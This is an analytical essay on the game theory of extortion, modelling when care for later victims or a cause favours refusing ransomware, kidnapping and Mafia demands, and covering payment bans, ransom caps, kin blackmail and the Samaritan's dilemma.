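A small example shows why combining concern for the other side with a firm minimum might work. An employer and a job candidate negotiate over pay and working from home. Getting their way on pay is worth 8 to the employer and 2 to the candidate, while getting their way on working from home is worth 2 to the employer and 8 to the candidate. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5. If the employer decides the pay and the candidate works from home, each gets 8. Two considerate people who give in easily may settle for 5 each because it looks fair and avoids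 an argument. If each insists on at least 6, they have to keep looking until they find the better deal. Two selfish negotiators with the same minimum could reach it too, but each has a reason to hide which issue matters more to them, because the other could demand a lot in return for giving way on that issue.

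## Ransom: when concern for other victims or a cause favours refusal

A bargainer who turns down a bad offer is no worse off than before, but a target who refuses an extorter suffers the threatened loss. So a selfish target pays whenever the demand is smaller than that loss. But paying harms other people, because ransoms finance further attacks and show criminals that attacking is profitable. A target who cares about later victims may therefore refuse a demand that a selfish target would pay.

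### The refusal inequality

Suppose an extorter demands D and will credibly inflict a loss of L if refused. Let H be the expected harm that paying does to others by encouraging later attacks. A target with a weight of α on those others pays if

L > D + α·H

Suppose criminals have encrypted files worth 10 to their owner and want 6 to unlock them, and paying would do 6 units of expected harm to later victims. A selfish owner pays, since she would rather lose 6 than 10. An owner who gives the harm to later victims a weight of α = 0.5 counts paying as a loss of 6 + 3 = 9, so she still pays. At α = 0.8 the loss is 10.8, so she refuses, as she would for any α above 2/3.

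H depends on how strongly attackers respond to payments. If each payment leads on average to half an additional attack, and later victims also pay 6, then one payment leads to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 additional attack in total, and H is 6. If each payment leads to 0.6 additional attacks, the total rises to 1.5 and H to 9, so an α above 0.44 is enough for refusal. Targets can rarely know these numbers, so two people who care equally about later victims may reasonably disagree about whether to pay.

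This result also depends on the target caring about later victims but not about the extorter. If she gives both the same weight α, her loss from paying is 6 − 6α + 6α = 6 whatever α is, so she never refuses in this example. Ill will towards the extorter favours refusal. With a weight of −0.5 on the extorter, she refuses once her weight on later victims exceeds 1/6.

A Kantian target asks what would happen if every target responded as it does. If everyone refused, criminals would have no reason to attack and the target would lose nothing. Refusing therefore costs it 10(1 − κ), while paying costs 6, assuming criminals would attack it if everyone paid. It refuses once κ exceeds 0.4, and doesn't need to estimate the effect of its own payment.

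### A demand to betray a cause

Sometimes what the extorter wants is itself harmful to something the target cares about. Suppose the secret police threaten a printer with a punishment that would cost him 10 unless he names the members of a banned union, and that naming them would cost the union 50. He refuses if

w·50 > 10

so his weight on the cause, w, must exceed 0.2. A printer who cares only about himself gives up the names, which cost him nothing.

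This refusal doesn't depend on discouraging future threats, because naming the members does the same damage even if the police will never threaten anyone else. A ransom in money can also damage a cause if the extorter spends it on weapons. If paying a ransom of 6 would do 40 units of damage to the cause, and the threatened loss is again 10, the target refuses once w exceeds 0.1.

The police can respond by threatening something worse. A printer with w = 0.3 will give up the names to avoid any loss greater than 15. They can also ask for less at a time. Suppose they demand ten names one by one and threaten the same punishment, a loss of 10, each time. Each name harms the union by 5, which counts as a loss of 1.5 to the printer, so if he considers only the current demand he will give it up. After ten names he has lost 15. If he foresees all ten demands and the police can punish him only once,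 he should refuse the first.

If the police already have the names, a printer who cares only about the union has no reason to suffer by withholding them. One who mainly values his own loyalty, as a donor might value the warm glow of giving, may still refuse.

### When refusal protects selfish targets

Suppose an attack costs the extorter 2 and a fraction q of targets would refuse a demand of 6. If the extorter can't tell in advance who will refuse, its average gain per attack is

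6(1 − q) − 2

This is negative once more than two thirds of targets would refuse. The following table shows the results for a hundred targets if the extorter attacks each of them once whenever attacks are profitable:

| Targets who would refuse | Extorter's average gain per attack | Loss to each refuser | Loss to each payer | Total loss to targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 6 | 600 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 840 |
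| 70 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 70 refusers, the 30 selfish targets are safe too, although they would have paid. With only 60, the attacks continue, and the refusers increase the total loss by giving up files they could have bought back. Costs vary among real extorters, so attacks should decline gradually as refusals become more common. But an altruist who knew that her refusal would deter no attacks would have an H of zero and no reason to refuse, whereas a Kantian might refuse even though it would benefit nobody.

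The share of victims who must refuse to stop attacks is 1 minus the ratio of the attack's cost to the ransom. If malware is cheap and an attack costs only 0.1, more than 98% must refuse. Extorters can also profit from a small minority who will pay a lot. In *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017) surveyed 149 people at a celebration day on a university campus. They asked how much people would pay to recover their files and how much compensation they would want for losing them. From the compensation figures, they estimated that the most profitable single demand was about £950, though only about 10% of victims would pay it. That demand would bring in £99 per victim, compared with about £60 from a demand of £150, which more than 40% would pay. The survey was small and the questions were hypothetical.

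Actual payments show the same problem. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments. Fewer than 30% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record, yet the gangs still collected about $820 million and the attacks continue.

### How extorters adjust their demands

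Hernandez-Castro and colleagues point out that each refusal benefits other people, because it lowers both the most profitable ransom and the criminals' profits. The more a victim takes this into account, they argue, the less she will be willing to pay. If paying does h units of harm to others for each unit of ransom, the largest demand she will accept is

L/(1 + α·h)

With files worth 10 and h = 1, a selfish victim will pay up to 10, one with α = 0.5 up to 6.67, and a perfect altruist (α = 1) up to 5. Concern for others works like a tax on the ransom. An extorter whose attacks cost 2 can still profit from a perfect altruist by asking for between 2 and 5, so concern for others may lower ransoms without ending them. Attacks on perfect altruists would become unprofitable only if each unit of ransom did more than 4 units of harm.

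Selfish victims can benefit from the lower price too. Suppose some victims are selfish, the rest have α = 1, and the extorter must demand the same amount from everyone. Only the selfish will pay 10, but everyone will pay 5. If most victims are altruists, the extorter earns more by demanding 5, and selfish victims pay half of what they otherwise would. If altruists are in the minority, the extorter demands 10, and the altruists refuse and lose their files.

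Kidnapping for ransom has a similar structure. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate a game that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1976. A kidnapper makes a demand and the family offers all or part of it. The kidnapper gains nothing by killing the hostage, but he might do so in anger, with a probability of

t·(1 − offer/demand)

where t is between 0 and 1. The police catch him with probability q, in which case the family of a released hostage gets the ransom back. If the hostage's death would cost the family W, the most profitable demand is

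D = t·W/((1 + t)(1 − q))

and the family pays it in full. With t = 0.5, q = 0.2 and W = 24, the demand is 10. Better policing raises it, because a family that expects to get its money back is willing to pay more. But better policing also makes kidnapping riskier. If X is what the kidnapper loses when the police catch him after a release, he stays at home if tW/(1 + t) is less than qX. In the example, X must be above 40.

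The family in Selten's model cares about the hostage but not about anyone else's relatives. If it also counts h units of harm to others for each unit the kidnapper keeps, this has the same effect as dividing W by 1 + αh. With α = 0.5 and h = 1, the demand falls from 10 to 6.67, and an X above 26.7 is enough to deter the kidnapper. Greater love for the hostage would raise W, which would increase both the demand and the X needed to deter him.

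Ransomware victims can reduce the threatened loss by keeping backups. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models an attacker and two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities, that choose how much effort to put into backups. A victim pays if the ransom is no more than the value of the data it would otherwise lose, and backups reduce that loss. If good backups reduce the loss from 10 to 5, even a selfish victim refuses to pay a ransom of 6. The attacker gives up if too few victims would pay enough to cover its costs, so one organisation's backups help to protect the others.

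Selfish organisations make too few backups for this purpose. In the model, organisations that expect a low ransom back up only as much as they would if ransomware didn't exist, because they plan to pay. Someone who cares about other potential victims therefore has a reason to back up her files before an attack, which may help them at much less sacrifice to her than losing the files later.

### Fines, subsidies and bans

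A government can try to make selfish victims behave as if they cared about later ones. Dey and Lahiri (2021), in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, model two selfish firms that may each suffer a breach in any period. A breached firm can pay the ransom or bear a larger loss, and each payment makes a breach more likely for both firms in the next period. Let z be the amount by which one payment raises a firm's probability of a breach, multiplied by the discount factor. For a ransom of 6 and a loss of 10, their formulas give these results:

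| z | What the firms do | Effect of banning payments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Both pay | Both firms are worse off |
| 0.2 to 0.29 | Both pay | Both firms are better off |
| 0.29 to 0.4 | One pays, the other refuses | The payer loses, but the other firm gains more |
| Above 0.4 | Both refuse | None |

When z is between 0.2 and 0.29, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At z = 0.25, their relative long-run costs are 10 each if both refuse and 12 each if both pay. If only one pays, it bears a cost of 8 and the other bears 13.3. By the thresholds for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, refusing becomes dominant once each firm gives the other's costs a weight of 0.6, so firms that cared this much about each other wouldn't need a ban. When z is below 0.2, even perfectly altruistic firms should pay, because the ransom saves the victim more than the additional attacks cost.

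Refusal can cost a victim far more than the ransom. Dey and Lahiri report that Atlanta refused to pay a $51,000 ransom in 2018 and then spent $17 million rebuilding its systems. Assuming that paying would have avoided this expense, even a city that valued other people's money as much as its own could justify refusing only if it thought the payment would do them nearly $17 million of harm.

Dey and Lahiri therefore consider a complete ban excessive. A government can't observe how much each firm stands to lose, and desperate firms could pay in secret. They prefer taxes on ransoms and subsidies for victims who refuse, although hidden payments would also escape a tax. At z = 0.25, refusing would become at least as good as paying, whatever the other firm did, if a tax raised the cost of paying from 6 to 7.5 or a subsidy cut the cost of refusing from 10 to 8.

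The journal version of this research, *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about taxes and subsidies. They can work if attackers don't adapt. If attackers do adapt, victims may become more willing to pay than before, and prohibition may be the only remedy. For example, an attacker could respond to a tax of 1.5 by reducing its demand from 6 to 4.5, so that the victim would still pay 6 in total.

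### Payment bans in 2026

The United Kingdom plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The government opened a consultation in January 2025 and confirmed the plan that July. *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, later suggested that the plan had lost momentum. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks* that the ban would be part of the National Security Bill.

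The ban is not yet law. The announcement included no timetable and did not explain how the government would enforce it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. In the United States, North Carolina and Florida already forbid payments by state agencies and local governments.

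Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents to the British consultation supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covers. But at a workshop in early 2025, described by Help Net Security, some of the 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry, thought a ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much. They argued that most attackers are opportunists who do not single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world's total. A ban that covers only a small share of victims will hardly change the average profit from an attack if attackers can't or don't distinguish between victims. If they do, the ban may protect hospitals and councils by sending the criminals to private firms instead.

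A ban also removes the choice from victims with very different losses. A council that has lost its parking records can wait for a backup, but a hospital without access to patient records may put lives at risk. Applying the refusal inequality would often lead the council to refuse and the hospital to pay, but a ban requires both to refuse.

### Do concessions encourage kidnapping?

The argument for refusing depends on payments leading to more attacks. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) give the most direct estimate in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and analysed the number of terrorist kidnappings with a changepoint model, which allows the underlying rate of events to shift at certain dates. They estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings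 in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period 1978–2013.

In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university news release by Horner (2016), Sandler says each concession leads to roughly one additional kidnapping, or "trading one for one". The additional hostage won't necessarily die. If the government makes a concession for the second hostage too, saving the first leads to the second's captivity and ransom, and then perhaps a third kidnapping. If the government always pays, the kidnappings have no obvious end. If it pays only once and then refuses, it may save the first hostage at the expense of the second.

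The study is observational, so other differences between countries could explain its results. Countries that make concessions may differ in how many of their citizens work in dangerous places, and a wave of kidnappings could itself lead to more concessions. Other researchers have doubted that refusing deters kidnappers at all. In a 2017 report for the think tank New America, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman found no sign that terrorists kidnap citizens of paying countries at disproportionate rates. They also found that hostages from countries that refused to pay were less likely to come home.

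Brandt and colleagues accept that refusing to pay does not keep a country's citizens safe. The United States had more victims than any other country, 84 since 2001, which Sandler attributes to the publicity that American hostages bring. He believes there would have been even more if it had paid. Refusal can't deter a kidnapper who wants publicity, so in these cases H may be small.

Evidence on ordinary criminal kidnapping comes from Italy, where a 1991 law required the authorities to freeze the assets of a victim's family so that they could not pay. *The Ransom Cap* (Dewan, 2026) reports that kidnappings fell sharply, but those that still happened lasted longer and were more violent. Later potential victims therefore benefited, but people who were still kidnapped were worse off.

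### Capping ransoms

Jewish law contains a much older compromise between paying and refusing. The Mishnah, a legal collection from about 200 CE, forbids communities to redeem captives for more than their value, "for the ordering of the world". The Talmud, which comments on the Mishnah, gives two possible reasons for this rule without deciding between them: high ransoms burden the community, and they may lead captors to seize more people.

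The two reasons conflict when a rich captive wants to buy his freedom with his own money. His payment places no burden on the community but may still encourage captors. The medieval commentators Rashi and the Rosh allowed him to pay whatever he wished, while Ramban and Rashba held him to the cap. In the refusal inequality, Ramban and Rashba counted the harm to later victims regardless of who paid the ransom.

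Dewan models the cap as a limit that a community imposes on its own members, because a father will pay far more to free his son than is good for other people's sons. Suppose a captor can sell a captive into slavery for 4 and the community values the captive's return at 10. If the community offers 3, the captor sells him. If it pays 4, he comes home and the captor earns no more than he would have in the slave market. If it pays 6, he also comes home, but kidnapping becomes profitable for people to whom an abduction costs between 4 and 6. The best cap is therefore 4, although it does not deter kidnappers who could already profit by selling captives into slavery.

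Modern kidnappers usually cannot sell a hostage to anyone else, so any ransom is pure profit to them. Dewan concludes that the community should then refuse to pay any ransom. This does not quite follow from the model, in which a captor with no other use for a captive would accept almost any sum, and a tiny ransom would free the captive while attracting very few new kidnappers. The case for total refusal is stronger if captors hold out for more or want something other than money. In 2011, for example, Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one soldier, Gilad Shalit. Released prisoners may fight again, so such an exchange can harm the country directly and also encourage more kidnappings.

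The best-known refusal in this tradition came from a hostage, Meir of Rothenburg, a leading German rabbi of the thirteenth century. He reportedly forbade his community to pay an enormous ransom for him because he feared that rulers would then imprison other scholars. Historians dispute whether this happened. If it did, he gave up his freedom out of concern for later victims, and his community had to put his wishes above its concern for him.

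### Refusing together

Refusal is easier when targets can count on each other. In Sicily, many businesses pay the Mafia a regular sum, the *pizzo*, to avoid arson or worse. Libero Grassi, a clothing manufacturer in Palermo, publicly refused to pay, and the Mafia murdered him in 1991. In 2004 a group of young people there founded Addiopizzo ("goodbye pizzo"), which publishes the names of businesses that refuse and asks customers to buy from them.

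A long public list of shopkeepers who refuse to pay the Mafia makes each of them less isolated, and may bring the share of refusers closer to the point where extortion is no longer profitable. Customers also reward refusal with their trade. If the Mafia demands 6 and threatens a loss of 10, extra trade worth more than 4 gives even a selfish shopkeeper a reason to refuse. Customers' concern for other victims can therefore take the place of the shopkeeper's own, much as a government subsidy for victims who refuse does. Unlike anonymous ransomware attackers, the Mafia knows where its targets live and can try to make an example of one of them, so joining the list early takes more courage than joining it late.

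### Reputation and fixed policies

It might seem that none of this requires concern for others, since a selfish target can also refuse in order to discourage later attacks. It can, if enough of those attacks would fall on the target itself. Suppose that paying 6 leads to 6 units of later harm, as before, but that a fraction s of this harm falls on the target. With a threatened loss of 10, the target refuses if

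s + α(1 − s) > 2/3

A selfish target refuses if more than two thirds of the later harm would be its own. If half of the harm would be its own, the target refuses when α is above 1/3. A household that criminals are unlikely to attack again has an s close to zero, so it has no reason to refuse if it is selfish.

Dey and Lahiri's model shows how quickly self-interest weakens as the number of targets grows. The next table extends the calculation from two firms to a hundred. In both columns a payment does about the same total damage, but with a hundred firms each bears only a small part of it (z is 0.25 for two firms and 0.005 for a hundred):

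| Long-run cost to a firm | Two firms | A hundred firms |
|---|---|---|
| All refuse | 10 | 10 |
| All pay | 12 | 12 |
| It alone pays | 8 | 6.03 |
| It alone refuses | 13.3 | 19.8 |
| Weight on each other firm that makes refusing dominant | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the larger group, a selfish firm that pays while the others refuse bears almost none of the later harm. If it refuses and the others pay, their ransoms encourage repeated attacks on it. Yet the weight a firm must give to harm to others before it refuses rises only from 0.6 to 0.8, because an altruistic firm counts the small harms to all the other firms.

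Selfish parties can give themselves a reason to prevent later harm, as kidnapping insurers do. In *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), an article for Good Authority, the political economist Anja Shortland explains that about 20 competing firms at Lloyd's of London write or reinsure all kidnapping insurance. A family that quickly pays a large ransom gets its relative back, but most of the harm falls on future victims and their insurers. The firms therefore follow common rules, which have experienced consultants bargain slowly and keep ransoms close to what kidnappers expect. Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks the rules. About 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, and most cases cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

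These insurers pay ransoms, but they protect later victims by keeping the price down. When the system fails, the price can rise fast. Shortland blames a few unusually large ransoms for the rapid growth of piracy off Somalia. The law prevents insurers from organising negotiations with terrorists in the same way, and governments have no comparable arrangement among themselves. Terrorists often torture or kill hostages from countries that refuse to pay, to put pressure on countries that might. One country's willingness to pay can therefore put hostages from other countries in greater danger if their own governments refuse.

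A selfish target could also adopt a policy of never paying. If extorters knew about the policy and believed it, they would have no financial reason to attack, and the target would lose nothing instead of 6. But if someone attacks anyway, the target can save 4 by paying, and extorters may expect it to do so. The target therefore needs something that binds it to the policy, such as a law or an insurance contract. In the encrypted files example, an owner with α above 2/3 doesn't need a binding constraint, because she still prefers to refuse after an attack.

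Extorters also have reputations to protect. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues argue that ransomware gangs should never offer discounts, since later victims would expect the same, and that this toughness is believable only while there are always more victims to come. Likewise, a business owner whose only reason for refusing to pay is her reputation has no reason to refuse the last demand before she retires. If she also cares about the gang's next victims, she still has a reason to refuse.

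## Threats against the people or causes one cares about

Refusing to pay may protect later victims, but it can also sacrifice a hostage whom the extorter already holds. Suppose the extorter will inflict a loss of L on a hostage unless the target pays D, and the target itself is in no danger. The target pays if

α·L > D

If the hostage stands to lose 20, a target who gives the hostage's losses a weight of α = 0.5 will pay up to 10, and an indifferent target will pay nothing. A kidnapper therefore can't profit from taking a child whose family doesn't want him back, unless someone else will pay.

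Each new attachment gives an extorter another possible threat. Suppose a woman would pay up to 10 to recover her files. She then has a son, for whom she would pay up to 50, and joins a church, which she would pay up to 15 to save from arson. An extorter who can carry out only one threat will choose the one that brings in the most after costs. As long as her old attachments stay as strong, new ones can improve the extorter's best option but can't make it worse. If she gives the same weight α to later victims, who would lose H if she paid, her limit falls to α(L − H). This is still more than an indifferent person would pay if L is greater than H.

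### What the extorter needs

The extorter also needs a believable threat, though not necessarily a violent one. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, study extorters who threaten to reward somebody. In their example, two players have these material payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
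| **Row plays Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bottom and Right are dominant, so both players get 10. An outsider threatens to give the column player 3 whenever it plays Left, unless the row player pays the outsider 2. With that reward, the column player would earn 11 from Left and 10 from Right, so it would switch to Left and leave the row player with 6. Paying leaves the row player with 8, so it pays. The outsider could demand anything below 4, which is what the row player would lose by refusing.

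The outsider must be bound to its threat, because after a refusal it would rather keep the 3. Both players must also know about the commitment. Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25% of games with two players and two actions each are vulnerable to this scheme. These games have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it gives at least one player its best possible outcome.

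In the donation game, caring about each other can get two players out of the prisoner's dilemma, but it can also expose them to extortion. Selfish players are safe from it because they both defect, and mutual defection is not the best outcome for either. But if both have α = 0.5, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, and it gives each a utility of 3, the most either can get. An outsider can then threaten to pay one of them slightly more than 0.5 to defect. The other would still cooperate, and its utility would fall to about 0.75, so it would pay up to 2.25 to prevent this, which is more than the 2 units of money it earns from cooperation.

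### Relatives who put themselves at risk

If the target cares about the extorter, the extorter can threaten to harm themselves. For example, a teenager might threaten to drop out of school unless his parents buy him a car. Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Kin Blackmail as a Coercive Route to Altruism*, model the same tactic among animals, with relatedness (r) in place of α.

Suppose a bird would raise five young by itself but only one if it helped its sister. With r = 1/2, Hamilton's rule favours helping only if the sister would gain more than eight. The sister expects to raise ten young alone. Before the bird decides, she takes a risk that will cut this to 2.5 unless the bird helps, in which case the danger disappears. Suppose help would also bring her three additional young. The last two columns add half of the other's young to each bird's own:

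| | Bird's young | Sister's young | Bird's total | Sister's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, no help | 5 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Risk, help | 1 | 13 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Risk, no help | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 |

Once the sister has taken the risk, the bird does better by helping, although it would have preferred that she not take the risk. Together the two birds raise 14 young instead of 15.

The bird would give in for any benefit to its sister above 0.5. But the sister also has a stake in the four young that the bird gives up, which count as two of her own, so she gains from the threat only if the help brings her more than two. Blackmail therefore lowers the required benefit from eight to two in this example. If the sister had no stake in the bird's young, the required benefit would fall to 0.5. If the bird's relatedness to her were only 1/4, it would give in only for a benefit above 8.5.

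Kennedy and Radford list four conditions for such blackmail. First, the blackmailer needs leverage, meaning enough to lose. If the sister expected only four young of her own, the bird would help only for a benefit of more than five. Second, she needs an opportunity to make her young depend on the bird, without giving up too much and without keeping the means to rescue them herself. Third, the risk must be well targeted, so that help is likely to remove it. If help works only 80% of the time, the required benefit rises from two to about four, and if it works half the time, blackmail is no longer worthwhile. Fourth, the help must bring a meaningful benefit, because a sister who only gets back what she put at risk gains nothing.

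The threat must be binding because the sister would want to save her young if the bird refused. If she still could, the bird would do better to ignore her. Richard Dawkins made this objection to Amotz Zahavi's older theory that fledglings scream to attract predators so that their parents will feed them to keep them quiet. If a parent ignored the screaming, the fledgling would have no reason to continue. By contrast, a bird that has already laid more eggs than she can feed alone can't take them back.

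There is little direct evidence of this kind of blackmail. Kennedy and Radford wrote that nobody had explicitly studied it, either in theory or in the field. The closest evidence they cite is field experiments suggesting that young pied babblers move to dangerous places to get more food, but the victims there would be the birds' parents. Another possible case is an African paper wasp, *Belonogaster juncea*, whose females very rarely raise a brood alone. Researchers usually blame a harsh environment. If the wasps are blackmailing their sisters, a lone female should be able to raise a brood by laying fewer eggs, which researchers could test.

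The model also shows how blackmail could begin. A blackmailer whose relatives do not respond to danger would only harm herself, but her tactic can spread if they have already evolved to help kin in trouble. Some ambrosia beetles may have evolved this way, since their offspring are more likely to stay and help when disease threatens the colony or when their mother lays more eggs.

### Exploitation without a threat

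A person can take advantage of someone's concern without making any threat. The economist James Buchanan described how in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. Suppose a brother decides whether to work, and his sister then decides whether to give him 2 units of money. The gift is worth 2 to him if he works and 5 if he doesn't, because he needs it more. She has α = 0.5:

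```
Brother works
   Sister gives:     brother 6, sister -2, her utility 1
   Sister refuses:   brother 4, sister  0, her utility 2    <- her choice

Brother does not work
   Sister gives:     brother 5, sister -2, her utility 0.5  <- her choice
   Sister refuses:   brother 0, sister  0, her utility 0
```

The brother gets 4 if he works and 5 if he doesn't, so he stays at home. His sister's utility is 0.5, when it could have been 2. If her α were below 0.4, she would refuse in either case and he would work. He only has to know what she will do, and doesn't have to demand anything or even intend to exploit her.

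She could avoid the problem by irrevocably refusing before he made his choice. He would then work, and she would get her best outcome. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, shows that when the sister can give any amount, she always gets her best outcome by moving first and never by moving last. A recipient who moves first can, in Dijkstra's words, "extort money from the Samaritan by working less."

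Buchanan's remedy was strategic courage, which means accepting a loss now by refusing to help, in order to get better behaviour later. Suppose the brother chooses every year, and one refusal would send him back to work for good. Refusing lowers the sister's payoff by 0.5 in the first year and raises it by 1.5 in every later year, so it is worthwhile if her discount factor is at least 0.25. If her α were 0.9, refusing would lower her payoff by 2.5 at first and raise it by only 1.1 a year afterwards, so she would need a discount factor of about 0.69. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* likewise concludes that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage. Its model also includes a dislike of helping people who don't reciprocate. If this dislike lowered the sister's payoff from supporting an idle brother by more than 0.5, she would refuse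 and he would go to work.

Buchanan also proposed sparing the helper the decision through institutions that keep people from becoming personally involved in welfare programmes (Dughera and Marciano, 2025, *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*). The sister could similarly put her money in a trust that pays out only if her brother has a job. It is less certain how often real recipients behave like the brother. According to a ProMarket article about families, welfare and foreign aid, the dilemma is frequent, but the evidence is not always clear.

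### When the altruist has the last word

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion, which he called the rotten kid theorem. Suppose a mother earns 100 and her selfish son earns 20, and she gives him enough to bring his share of the family's income up to 40%. (Her concern must grow as he gets poorer, like Zoë's for her flatmate, because with a constant α below 1 she would give him nothing.) She gives him 28, which leaves him with 48 and her with 72. Now suppose he could earn 2 more by taking her car on a day when she needs it to earn 5. The family's income would fall from 120 to 117 and his 40% share from 48 to 46.8, so he doesn't take the car.

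As long as his mother shares out the family's money in this way, the son gains from anything that raises the total and loses from anything that lowers it. He also loses from harm to his siblings if she supports them too. In Friedman's *The Economics of Altruism*, a rotten kid kicks his sister only if the kick is worth more to him than avoiding it is worth to her.

The mother must make her gift after he acts. If she gives him the 28 in advance, he takes the car and ends up with 50 instead of 48. Dijkstra credits this point to Jack Hirshleifer, who illustrated it with King Lear, who gave his daughters everything while he still depended on them. Collins, in *Altruists and the knowledge problem*, summarises Hirshleifer's reply to Becker and adds that a child normally has the last word over its parents. Parents can partly regain it by leaving money in a will. A son who can bind himself to wreck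 the car unless his mother gives him more also has the last word, because he carries out the threat after she has decided.

The theorem also fails if the son doesn't need his mother's money. If each of them earned 60, he would already have more than 40% and would take the car. A large enough gain at her expense has the same effect. If the son who earns 20 could gain 30 by costing his mother 50, each would have 50. She would then give him nothing, but he would still have more than the 48 he gets by behaving well.

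In the Samaritan's dilemma, the sister also moves last but gets no such benefit from it. Dijkstra explains the difference by how much an altruist must give up to make the other person better off. When only money matters, a gift of 1 always makes the son 1 better off. The brother, however, can make his sister's gift more valuable to him by not working. Her 2 units are worth 2 to him if he works and 5 if he doesn't. In kin blackmail, the bird's sister likewise makes its help more valuable by taking a risk. By giving up four young, the bird can add three to her brood before she takes the risk and 10.5 afterwards.

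The general condition comes from Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*. If a is the list of everyone's actions and x is the money a child ends up with, each child's utility must have the form

u = A(a)·x + B(a)

The children may differ in B, but A must be the same for all of them, so that no child can make money more valuable to itself than to its siblings. In a later encyclopedia entry, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) writes that the theorem fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". A child who enjoys leisure can work too little in order to attract larger gifts. The theorem can also fail when people choose between spending and saving, or face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move house. A caring person can therefore rely on the theorem for protection only when she controls the money, gives it last and deals with people who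 care only about money.

### The cost of a threat and who is watching

An extorter also has to consider the cost of carrying out a threat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann imagines that Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If the money at risk instead belonged to Bob's son, to whom Bob gives a weight of 0.5, Bob would pay up to $5,000 to protect it. But if he refuses, pressing the button still costs Alice $500 and earns her nothing, so he can ignore her unless something binds her to press it.

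Alice's threat can become credible if other people are watching. Suppose that pressing the button would frighten her later targets into paying her $800 more. She would then gain $300 by pressing it after a refusal, so her threat would be credible even if nothing bound her to carry it out. If pressing it also cost her $400 in lost business with people who no longer trusted her, she would lose $100 overall and the threat would not be credible. Baumann expects the effects on reputation to usually hurt the person who makes the threat, but he is unsure, since members of the Mafia may gain respect by carrying out theirs.

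Other people also see how Bob responds to threats. If paying $1,000 would lead to further demands costing him another $3,000, giving in costs him $4,000 in total. He would pay that to protect $10,000 belonging to a son with a weight of 0.5, but not to a nephew with a weight of 0.3. Anyone who sees him pay $4,000 to protect his son's $10,000 also learns whom to threaten next time and that Bob's weight on his son is at least 0.4.

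The prospect of retaliation can also deter Alice. In Baumann's example, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If he is certain to press it after an attack, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. A selfish Bob would have no reason to press it once the damage was done. But a father whose son has just lost everything might hate Alice enough to press it, and any weight on her below −0.5 would suffice. A strong attachment can therefore make a threat both more tempting and more dangerous for the person making it.

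The outcome also depends on who else cares about the hostage. If powerful people share Bob's concern, they may help him retaliate. An extorter who also cares about the hostage will be reluctant to carry out the threat. When an extorter threatens something that many people value and demands money from all of them, each has a reason to hold back in the hope that the others will pay.

### One attachment or a thousand

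Concern for a large number of people may be hard to exploit if the target cares only a little about each. Suppose an extorter can inflict a loss of 100 on one person, or on each of a thousand people at once. The next table shows the most that three different targets would pay to prevent this, if they had enough money:

| Whom the target cares about | Threat to one person | Threat to all thousand |
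|---|---|---|
| One of them, with a weight of 1 | 100 (if it is that person) | 100 |
| All thousand, with a weight of 0.001 each | 0.1 | 100 |
| All thousand, with a weight of 1 each | 100 | 100,000 |

The first two targets have the same total concern for others. But if taking a hostage costs the extorter 2, it can profit from the first but not the second. To get 100 out of the second, it would have to seize all thousand people, which would cost 2,000.

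Spreading concern more widely helps only if the target cares less about each person as a result. The third target would pay as much for any one of the thousand as the first would pay for its only attachment, and the extorter can choose whoever has the fewest guards. But the third target would pay less if it had better uses for its money. If each unit of money could bring 5 units of benefit to others among the thousand, paying a ransom of 20 would deprive them of 100 units of benefit, so the target would pay at most 20 for a hostage it values at 100.

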